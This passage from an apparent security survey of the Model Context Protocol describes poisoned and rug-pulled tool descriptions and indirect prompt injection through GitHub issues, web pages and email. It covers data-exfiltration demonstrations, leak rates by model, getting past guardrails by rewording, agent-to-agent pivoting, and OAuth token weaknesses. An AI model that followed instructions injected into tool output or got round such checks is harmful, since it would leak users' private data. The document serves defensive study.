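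Kraishan counted 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registered name but moved their address to a different host, the closest thing to a rug pull in these data. He considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a change of hosting provider from a takeover.

Change looks slower in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), where only 3.3% of servers had a changed registry description within 30 days and 6.9% within 89. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's percentage excludes servers with a single version and covers up to eleven months. The servers that changed in Kraishan's study make up 21% of the whole registry, compared with about a quarter of Bharti's servers that changed some part of their entry in three months.

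Neither study measured tool definitions, the text that matters most for poisoning. The registry holds a short summary of each server, at most 100 characters according to Bharti, but not its tool definitions. A server's operator could therefore rewrite every description that models read, and the registry would show no change.

A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. Chen and colleagues sent the same queries to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, with the software versions fixed. Seven tools began to give different responses. The researchers do not present these changes as malicious, but comparing descriptions would not have revealed any of them.

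### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs combined a rug pull with shadowing. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two servers. The trusted server let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other server, which Invariant Labs controlled as the attacker, offered a trivial fact of the day.

When the user installed the second server, its description was harmless, and the user approved it. The server sent a poisoned description the next time it started. The client, Cursor, did not notify the user that the description had changed.

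The new description concerned WhatsApp rather than daily facts. It led the model to redirect the user's outgoing message to the attacker's number and add the user's chat history, which the agent had already loaded into its context. The attack did not require the agent to call the attacker's tool.

The data left in a WhatsApp message from the user's own account to the attacker, so WhatsApp's encryption did not protect it. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, because the server only supplied text.

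The user could still have stopped the attack, because Cursor asked for confirmation before sending the message. But the request was to use the trusted WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to allow. The dialog identified the recipient only by phone number, which people who rely on their contact list may not recognize. It also showed only the start of the message, which looked like an ordinary greeting. The user would have had to scroll sideways to see the stolen history.

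The user gave two approvals, but neither covered the harmful text. The first came before the description changed. The second was for the tool call that resulted from the poisoned description, but the user was shown that call with the important part hidden and no sign that another server had influenced it.

The software developer Simon Willison called this demonstration even more concerning than Invariant Labs' previous one, in which a poisoned calculator tool obtained a private file. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks, reported no success rate and used the clients and models of early 2025. But the conditions the attack needs, a shared context and a tool description that can change, do not depend on a particular model.

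### Seven clients compared

Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of client affects the outcome. In November 2025, they connected seven clients to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. The clients were Claude Desktop, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, the code-editor extensions Cline and Continue, and the agent-building program Langflow.

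The researchers tried four kinds of poisoned description, each meant to cause a different harm:

- the model reads private files and passes their contents to the tool;
- the model reports the user's requests and other tool calls to a logging tool;
- the model shows the user a link that conceals its real destination;
- the model downloads a script from the internet and runs it.

They rated an outcome safe if the client prevented the attack, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected:

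| Client | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

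Of the 28 outcomes, 16 were safe, seven were partial and five were unsafe. Four of the unsafe outcomes were in Cursor. No client was safe against all four attacks.

Some of the ratings need qualification. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because, according to the researchers, a text terminal cannot generate links, so their passes are little evidence that they would resist the instruction. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed" to, so the request may have contributed as much to those two results as the poisoned description did. Each combination also has one verdict and no success rate, although a model can respond differently to the same text on another attempt.

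Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They say that every client except Gemini CLI used the same model, but their list of tested software shows several default models for Cursor and an older Claude model for Langflow. Cursor's poor result could therefore be partly due to its models. The better evidence for their view comes from the four clients that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Cline also ran a second model). Each fell short on exactly one attack, which was different for each client.

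Much of the protection still came from the model. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions when a server was added, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partially. Continue had no mechanism for detecting injections, yet it blocked three of the four attacks, most likely because the model refused to carry them out. A user who switches to a model less likely to refuse could lose that protection without seeing any change in the client software.

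The confirmation dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every value that a tool would receive, but, as in the WhatsApp case, the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. People who approve many calls a day also tend to stop reading the dialogs. The tested versions are now a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the ratings are a poor guide to which client is safest today.

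### Honest tools with inaccurate descriptions

A malicious tool's description can leave out what the code does, so the attack doesn't require an instruction in the description. MCP does not check that a tool's description matches its code, and two large studies have found frequent mismatches in tools whose developers probably meant no harm.

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) compared the documentation of 10,240 servers with their code. The researchers' software used a language model to list the functions in the code and those in the documentation, then calculated how much of the code's behavior the documentation covered. It ignored functions that were documented but missing from the code, because the researchers were looking for concealed behavior.

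| Share of behavior that matched the documentation | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

The last two groups make up about 13% of the total. One server's documentation described access to a brokerage's data but did not mention that the code could place and cancel orders. Another server was described as offering read-only access to GitHub but contained a function that changed user information. The most severe mismatches were largely absent among the most popular servers.

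This study relied on files such as a project's README, which people read before installing a server. The model may receive more accurate information, because a tool that places orders can have a correct description of its own even if the README never mentions the tool.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked at the descriptions that the model uses for individual tools. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, they gathered the code that a call would run and asked a language model whether that code was consistent with the description. They also asked whether it was inconsistent, because models tend to agree with the way a question is framed. When the two answers conflicted, they used a further query to decide.

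They found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93%, spread over 35% of the servers. The share of servers is much higher than Li and colleagues' 13% because a server counts if it has even one inconsistent tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description, and excluding them raises the share of inconsistent tools to 11.2%.

Two of the researchers checked by hand 200 tools that the software had labeled inconsistent and 200 that it had labeled consistent. Eight in the first group and five in the second were mislabeled. The second kind of error affects more tools in the full collection because far more tools there are consistent. If both error rates hold across the collection, about 13% of the tools with descriptions are described inaccurately.

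The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised more than the code delivered. About a quarter of the cases involved undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Some of the examples would be serious whatever the developer intended:

| What the description said | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looked up exchange rates |
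| Asks the user before placing an order on an exchange | Placed the order without asking |
| Converts a PDF on the user's own machine | Uploaded the PDF to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeated it and added a secret key |

The developer of the PDF tool may have switched to an online conversion service and forgotten to update the description. An attacker who wanted to collect people's documents could publish the same description with similar code. In either case, a reviewer can see that the tool uploads documents but not why, and the attacker can call the discrepancy an oversight.

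Malicious tools are also hard to find among the many honest mistakes. Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, five of them malicious. At the rate Shi and colleagues found, a perfect check for mismatches would flag about 1,000 tools. A reviewer would have to examine about 200 of these, on average, to find one attack, and would get used to seeing harmless explanations.

Common security scanners do not solve this problem because they look for other signs, such as hidden instructions, which an incomplete description need not contain. Of 197 tools that Shi and colleagues had manually confirmed as inconsistent, the MCP scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 and another, MCP-Shield, flagged 21. The researchers' own software found 192, but it had already flagged most of the sample, so the comparison favors it.

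In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional annotations, such as the one for whether a tool only reads data. Annotations from an untrusted server may be false, but if honest developers filled them in and kept their descriptions up to date, reviewers would have fewer harmless mismatches to check and would more easily notice a tool that secretly uploads files.

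## Harmful instructions in data returned by trusted servers

A legitimate server with accurate tool descriptions can still return harmful text, because other people often wrote the content it returns. A mail server returns messages that strangers sent the user, and a search tool returns pages that anyone could have published. Any of this text can contain an indirect prompt injection. Unlike tool poisoning, this attack does not require the attacker to run a server, only to put text where the agent will read it.

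### Three conditions for a data leak

An injected instruction can do only what the agent's tools allow. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent can read private data;
- text written by the attacker can reach the agent;
- the agent can send data to a place the attacker can see.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Sending an email meets it, but so does loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because a web address can contain stolen data. One tool can also meet several conditions. For example, an email account holds private messages and accepts new ones from anyone, and most mail tools can send as well as read.

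These are the conditions for theft, but an agent that lacks one of them can still cause other harm. For example, an agent needs only the attacker's text and a tool that can delete files to delete the user's files.

Willison argues that MCP makes the dangerous combination common because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. He has collected dozens of examples of similar attacks on finished products such as Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the channel through which stolen data could leave. But if a user connects one company's mail server to another company's file server, neither company controls the whole path the data takes.

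### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an outsider could use such an issue to obtain data from the owner's private repositories.

The researchers staged the attack on a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to GitHub's official MCP server. As the attacker, they could write only to the public repository's issues, where they posted an issue containing an instruction. They then acted as the owner and asked the agent to look at the open issues.

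The agent read the issue, looked through the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could have read, disclosed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The server's code had no conventional flaw, such as a missing permission check. It returned the issue accurately, and the owner had the right to make every later call. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server acts through the user's own account, so the agent could reach whatever the owner could. This makes the agent a confused deputy. A patch that blocked reading issues, reading private code or opening pull requests would have stopped the attack, but also the work people install the server to do.

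Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own commercial software can enforce.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful owner could have refused. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "always allow" instead, but gives no figure. It also says that the problem affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. The demonstration only partly supports this. It shows that the path exists for any agent with the same access, but the researchers describe one model in one client and report no success rate.

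### What GitHub has changed

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its remote MCP server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories and block exposed secrets, such as access tokens. This check would probably not have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a travel plan does not look like a credential.

Two further protections followed in December. In one, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters, hidden HTML and other concealed text from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. This filter is on by default. It removes instructions that a human reader would not see, but not those written in ordinary visible English.

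The other protection, lockdown mode, is optional and much stricter. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from people with push access, which is permission to change the code. With lockdown on, the agent in the Pacman demonstration would have received an error instead of the attacker's issue.

However, many projects use agents specifically to read what strangers write. GitHub's documentation lists sorting new issues and detecting spam among the jobs for which developers can safely turn lockdown off, provided the workflow has other safety controls. With lockdown off, outsiders' text reaches the model, so those controls have to stop any attack.

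Lockdown mode has also had a flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026), published in June, describes how a server shared by several people over HTTP used the first person's credentials to check repository access for everyone. According to Docker's entry on the same flaw, an incorrect result from this check could let an outsider's text reach the model. The flaw affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 and was rated medium severity.

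A similar leak turned up in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product in which an agent responds automatically to events in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a demonstration by the security company Noma. The researchers' workflow read each newly assigned issue, could post comments, and had read access to the organization's other repositories. After they filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive, the agent posted the contents of a file from a private repository as a public comment.

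GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by varying the wording. The workflow started by itself once an automated process had assigned the issue. The Pacman attack had needed the owner to ask a question and approve the calls, either then or in advance, whereas in Levi's example an outsider only had to file the issue.

### A path through several servers

The GitHub server met all three conditions by itself. Servers that each meet only one condition can have the same effect together, because the model can pass the result of one tool to the next. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this a parasitic toolchain attack and divides it into three stages.

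In one example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and one post contains an attacker's instruction. When the search tool returns the post, the instruction enters the model's context. The model then uses a file tool to read a configuration file containing access keys, and a mail tool to send the keys to the attacker. The attack combines three tools because the search tool cannot read files and the file tool cannot send mail. The attacker controls none of the three servers and doesn't need to know in advance which ones the user has installed.

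To find out how common suitable tools are, the researchers collected 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools, from three public directories. A language model first picked out tools that seemed relevant from their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its choices. The researchers then ran the candidates in Cursor to see whether each could do what its description suggested:

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers with at least one such tool |
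|---|---|---|
| Fetches text that an outsider could have written | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| Any of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

The 27.2% includes servers that work as intended, such as a mail server that sends mail or a file server that reads files, so it does not measure how many servers are defective. Only two servers had all three capabilities, so the danger comes almost entirely from combining servers. If someone connected ten servers drawn at random from this collection, the chance of having all three capabilities would be about 20%. But users choose servers for their work, and mail, files and web search are obvious choices, so many will have all three capabilities with far fewer than ten servers.

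The counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed an account with an outside service that the researchers could not easily open, and others did not run reliably. The first stage flagged 5,666 tools as potentially relevant, more than five times the number the researchers could confirm.

They also built ten complete paths, nine of which combined tools from different servers, and tried each one ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Nine of the ten paths leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts did. The most reliable path, through a web page, a file and an email, worked eight times out of ten. The one that never worked required the model to put a work plan into the title of a music collection. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model follows an instruction more readily when the tools are naturally related.

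### How much depends on the model

Zhao and colleagues then tested the path through a web page, a file and an email with five clients, six named models and Cursor's automatic choice of model. They used three wordings of the instruction and five attempts per combination, again with automatic approval. Adding up their results for each model gives these totals:

| Model | Leaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
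| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

The researchers conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the model. Huang and colleagues had thought the client mattered more for poisoned descriptions. The results for GPT-4.1 show that both can matter. It leaked data in nine of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in only three of 60 across the other four clients.

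The two zeros are encouraging and count against Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick any agent that meets the three conditions, but they do not establish immunity. Zero leaks in 75 attempts is compatible with a true rate of a few percent. The researchers also used fixed wordings, whereas a determined attacker can keep revising the text until something works, as Levi's team did with GitHub's guardrails. All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier.

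Automatic approval made the tests easier for the attacker, but it is not unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent act without asking. Willison notes that Claude Code's auto mode, which does not ask about every action, has since become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### From one agent to the next

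Some companies divide work among several agents that exchange requests and results as text, so an instruction that enters through one agent can reach another. For example, one agent might read customers' support tickets and pass tasks to a second agent that can query the company's database. If a stranger's ticket contains an instruction and the first agent includes it in a task, the second agent receives a request from another of the company's agents, with no sign that a stranger wrote part of it.

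Data can leak even if neither agent meets all three conditions. The ticket agent reads outsiders' text but has no access to the database, and the database agent never sees a ticket. A filter based on authorship, like GitHub's lockdown mode, would not help at the second step, because the author is now a trusted agent.

The security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin has described chains of this kind, according to *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. In what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, an attacker enters through one protocol, such as a messaging protocol between agents, and uses the agents' trust in each other to reach what another protocol makes available. Every component in the chain may be working normally during the attack. An MCP server is an attractive final target because it may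 hold credentials for internal services.

The article describes possible chains of infection between agents but reports no success rate or victims. Its headline, which says that agents have learned to infect one another, suggests an outbreak. The mechanism it describes supports its advice that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorization for sensitive actions.

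### Demonstrations and real attacks in 2026

The clearest attack on real users in 2026 involved Cline, a coding assistant that Huang and colleagues included in their comparison of clients. Cline's developers used an agent to sort new issues on their GitHub repository automatically, and a configuration error gave it far more permissions than it needed. Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an instruction in an issue's title could lead to the theft of the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline (The Hacker News, 2026).

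Khan disclosed the flaw on February 9. On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage seems to have been small, since OpenClaw is not malicious and its background service did not start, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute something much more harmful.

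Accounts of the cause differ in detail. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown attacker exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attacker had noticed Khan's test before he published anything. Khan said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he ran his test on a copy of the repository. Cline's short summary mentions only a compromised token. The Hacker News and Snyk both link the theft to the prompt injection, so the incident is good evidence that criminals can use the technique. It is weaker evidence about MCP because the reported attack went through an automated GitHub workflow and did not depend on an MCP server.

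Other widely reported cases from 2026 were demonstrations. One in April used GitHub comments to hijack coding agents from several companies. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agents Read the Comments, Then Spill Secrets*, nobody had confirmed broad exploitation when the researchers disclosed the attack. In June, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that a harmless-looking repository could lead Claude Code to give an attacker remote access to a developer's computer. The OECD's incident record for this demonstration is titled *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which could easily be mistaken for news of an actual break-in.

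Attempts at indirect prompt injection may be increasing. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point that detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The detection count does not show how many attempts resulted in theft, and it may include researchers' tests and false alarms.

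A leak by an agent does not prove that anyone attacked it. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes how agents at more than 300 organizations published internal images, including billing records. It attributes the leak to the coding agents and mentions no outside attacker.

*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud itself responded to a developer's routine cloud queries with English text instructing his agent to hand over details of his computer and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said that this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such prompts. The developer did not supply the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent supplied it.

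The queries went through a command-line tool rather than MCP, but an MCP server that relays an outside service's error messages could pass on the same kind of text. The developer had checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's address. The certificate correctly identified the sender but could not show whether an agent should follow the instructions in the message.

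## Authorization and the misuse of an agent's credentials

An agent that reads private files or sends messages uses its user's access rights. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. Over a network, MCP handles both mainly through access tokens. An attacker who steals a token, or gets a program to misuse one, can reach the user's data without giving the model any text to read.

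### Who has to prove what

Suppose the user's assistant connects to a remote MCP server for the company's document archive, and this server stores the files with an outside company. A separate authorization server, which may be the company's ordinary login service, checks the user's identity and issues access tokens.

| Who | What they have to show | To whom | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Identity and consent | Authorization server | Login and consent page |
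| Client | Which program it is | Authorization server | Client ID |
| Authorization server | That a response came from it | Client | Issuer identifier |
| Client | That the user has granted it access | Archive server | Access token |
| Archive server | That it may use the stored files | Storage company | A separate access token |

Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships are familiar from older systems, but that MCP brings many of them together across organizations. One client may use many servers, each with its own authorization server.

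The model does not appear in the table. The host's software holds the token, and none of these checks shows whether a call came from the user's request or from an instruction injected into a web page.

### How a client obtains an access token

MCP uses OAuth, an established standard by which a user can give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes this sequence for connections over HTTP:

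1. The client calls the archive server without a token. The server refuses with the HTTP status 401 and tells the client where to find a metadata document. It can also name the scope the client needs, which is a permission such as `files:read`.
2. The document lists the authorization servers that the archive server uses. The client picks one and fetches that server's own metadata, which includes its issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name.
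3. The client obtains a client ID, unless it already has one.
4. The client generates a random secret and computes a second value from it that does not reveal the secret. It records the issuer identifier and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the second value, the scopes, the archive server's address and a redirect address, where the browser should return afterward.
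5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a single-use authorization code and, ideally, its issuer identifier.
6. The client checks the identifier, then sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The archive server checks that the token is valid, is meant for this server and covers the operation.

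The secret is part of a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 cannot exchange it for a token without the secret.

In step 2, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) also requires the client to reject metadata if its issuer identifier differs from the one the client used to find it. The client therefore rejects a document that an attacker publishes at their own address under the name of the company's login service.

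### Scope and lifetime

The damage from a stolen access token depends on what the token permits and how long it remains valid. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that a client start with minimal permissions. If the client later tries something that needs more, the server can refuse with a 403 status and name the missing scope, which the client can then ask the user to approve.

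This depends on careful server developers. If the first refusal doesn't name a scope, the specification tells the client to request every scope in the server's published list because, according to the project, a general-purpose client usually cannot judge which permissions a particular server's work requires. If a developer publishes every possible scope, clients will request tokens that can read files, change databases and administer accounts, even when the user only wants to look up one document.

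A token can also gain permissions during a long task. The current specification recommends that a client requesting a new scope include the scopes it requested before, so that it does not lose permissions it still needs. An agent that first reads files and later has to delete one may end up with a token that allows both. This saves the user repeated approvals, but it lets anyone who steals the token do more with it.

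Broad scopes do harm even if nobody steals the token. In the GitHub demonstration, the injected instruction could reach private repositories because the server had what the NSA calls blanket access. The agency also reports, without giving a count, that implementations with authentication often fail to distinguish reading data from changing or deleting it.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification required servers to reject expired tokens. It also covered refresh tokens, which clients use to get new access tokens without another login. Authorization servers had to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that cannot keep a permanent secret, such as desktop programs. The NSA was describing this version when it wrote that the core specification sets no requirements for managing tokens over their lifetime, so its claim is too strong. But the agency is right that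 the specification sets no maximum lifetime for an access token. The current version still only recommends a short one.

### Tokens passed on to another service

The archive server needs access to the storage company's files, and a developer might have it forward the token it received from the client. The specification forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

Because of forwarding, the storage company may log a call under the wrong program. A client holding a token that the storage company accepts could also bypass the archive server and any limits it enforces. If several services accept the same token, someone who breaks into one can use the tokens found there at the others.

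To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server to reject any token not meant for it. The archive server must get a separate token from the storage company's authorization server to call that company. Some authorization servers ignore the server name in the client's request, in which case the archive server has to verify in some other way that the token is meant for it.

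Passthrough seems to be uncommon in published code. Kraishan's scan of the public registry found it in about 0.54% of servers (some 78) after a correction for false alarms. The correction does not add cases the scanner missed. Before the correction, passthrough and overly broad permissions together were more common in remote servers (2.09%) than in local ones (1.25%). They also matter more in remote servers, because a remote server holds the user's credential on someone else's computer.

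### Consent given to one client and used by another

Even with separate tokens, the archive server can become a confused deputy. The storage company identifies the archive server by one fixed client ID, however many clients connect to it. When the user first approves access, the storage company's authorization server may store that approval in the user's browser and skip the consent page next time.

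The user meant to approve access for their own assistant. If an attacker has registered another client with the archive server, the storage company receives the same client ID for both and may apply the stored approval to the attacker's client. The attacker still has to get the user to open a link, but the user may never see a consent page for the new client.

The storage company cannot fix this because it cannot tell which client is behind the request. The archive server can identify the client, so the specification requires it to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding the user to the storage company. The project's guidance also requires the consent page to name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result.

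### One authorization server mistaken for another

A client that uses a dozen servers may deal with as many authorization servers, some of which it discovers only while running. An attacker who controls one of them may be able to mount a mix-up attack, in which the client sends the attacker an authorization code issued by an honest server. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an article on the July revision by the software company Tigera, reports that the relevant change's drafters consider such attacks more common in MCP because one client deals with so many servers.

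The underlying fault is a protocol mismatch in which the client has a genuine code but is wrong about who issued it, much like the confusion between two tools called `search`. PKCE does not help, because the client sends the secret it relies on to the attacker along with the code.

The 2026-07-28 version requires the client to compare the issuer identifier in the response with the one it recorded before opening the browser. It must do so before it sends the code anywhere. What happens if the identifier is missing depends on whether the authorization server's metadata states that it sends one:

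| Metadata states that the server sends its identifier | Identifier in the response | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compare, and reject if different |
| Yes | Missing | Reject |
| No | Present | Compare, and reject if different |
| No | Missing | Proceed |

The check in the last row gives no protection when an honest authorization server omits the identifier, which servers should send but do not have to. The release post nevertheless describes the change as closing the hole. The project expects to make the identifier mandatory in a future revision, which would come closer to a full fix.

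The revision also ties a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Suppose the archive server's metadata now names a different authorization server, perhaps because the company changed its login provider or because an attacker altered the metadata. A client that reused its old credentials could send them to an untrusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to register again instead. If the developer or the user arranged the credentials in advance, the client should report an error.

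### From dynamic registration to metadata documents

Client IDs are awkward in MCP because a client's developer cannot know every server its users will choose. The early rules relied on dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its name and redirect addresses to the authorization server and receives an ID immediately. No person has to be involved, but the authorization server has no evidence of the client's identity beyond what the client sends, so anyone can register a program under a well-known name.

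Dynamic registration also caused ordinary mismatches. Some authorization servers treated every client as a website and rejected desktop programs, whose redirect address is on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog requires clients to specify their application type.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposes using a web address as the client ID. The client's developer publishes a short document at that address with the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that the ID in it matches the document's address and that the requested redirect address is on the list. An impostor can copy the name but cannot publish a document on the real developer's domain. The same ID works with every authorization server that supports the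 method.

The document proves who controls a domain, but for desktop programs it cannot show which program on the user's computer is listening at the redirect address. A malicious local program could refer to a real client's document and receive the authorization code itself. The authorization server must therefore show the user the host name of the redirect address, and should add a warning if all of a client's redirect addresses are local.

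The July revision deprecated dynamic registration but did not remove it. According to the Model Context Protocol project's registry of deprecated features, it can be removed only in a revision released on or after July 28, 2027.

### The rules from 2024 to 2026

Each dated version added to the authorization rules:

| Version | Main rules on authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authentication requirements for remote servers |
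| 2025-03-26 | First OAuth rules, with PKCE required and dynamic registration recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | Tokens tied to one server, and passthrough forbidden |
| 2025-11-25 | Metadata documents recommended, and dynamic registration reduced to an option |
| 2026-07-28 | Issuer check, credentials tied to their issuer, and dynamic registration deprecated |

In the main example of the March 2025 specification, the MCP server issued its own tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June version limited the MCP server to checking tokens and left issuing them to an authorization server, which can be a separate service (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The developer of a small archive tool, for example, could then rely on an existing login service. The November version added a way for users to approve further scopes as needed (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

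Sources disagree about how much of this is required. Zavodchik and colleagues, writing for Akamai before the final release, say that the July revision "forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements". OAuth 2.1 is a draft that consolidates the OAuth standard and drops some of its weaker methods. The NSA, writing about the previous version, says that authorization is optional.

The final specification supports the NSA, stating that authorization is optional, as every version since March 2025 has done. The Akamai article is right that the authorization rules are strict, but they apply only to developers who choose to use MCP's authorization system. The July revision did not introduce these rules; the requirements for OAuth 2.1 and PKCE date from March 2025.

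What the specification asks for depends on the connection:

| Connection | Authorization required? | If the developer includes it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP | No | Should follow MCP's OAuth rules |
| Local process (stdio) | No | Should not follow those rules, and should take credentials from the environment |
| Any other transport | No | Must follow established security practices for that transport |

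MCP implementations that follow the OAuth rules over HTTP must meet many requirements. Authorization servers must implement OAuth 2.1, use encrypted connections and accept only redirect addresses that exactly match registered ones. MCP servers must publish the metadata document and refuse tokens meant for other servers. Clients must use PKCE, name the server they want a token for and check any issuer identifier they receive.

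A remote server that lets anyone run its tools can comply with the specification. This is reasonable for a public weather service but dangerous for a company's archive. A remote server can also use a fixed API key, a password for programs that typically works until someone revokes it. This goes against a recommendation but doesn't break a binding rule.

### How public servers handle credentials

A local server that follows the advice to take credentials from the environment reads them from settings on the user's machine. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many MCP tools kept long-term API keys there in plain text, often in files that any account on the computer could read. These tools included official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps.

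Long-lived credentials were also common in published code. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analyzed more than 5,200 open-source servers. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived ones such as API keys, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

The largest measurement of running servers is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 28,715 candidate addresses through search engines for internet-connected devices, attempted an MCP handshake with each and confirmed 7,973 live servers:

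| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The first figure has some independent support. In a company blog post last updated in March 2026, Bloomberry reports that 38.7% of the servers whose authentication method it could determine used no authentication.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers tested in July 2026 not using OAuth. That figure includes servers that use fixed tokens or API keys, so it is not the share of servers without protection. Padilla also left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, so the sample leans toward open ones. In the one scan where he counted servers whose tools anyone could run without a credential, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

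Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the unauthenticated servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common were these:

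- 114 servers let an anonymous client register any redirect address.
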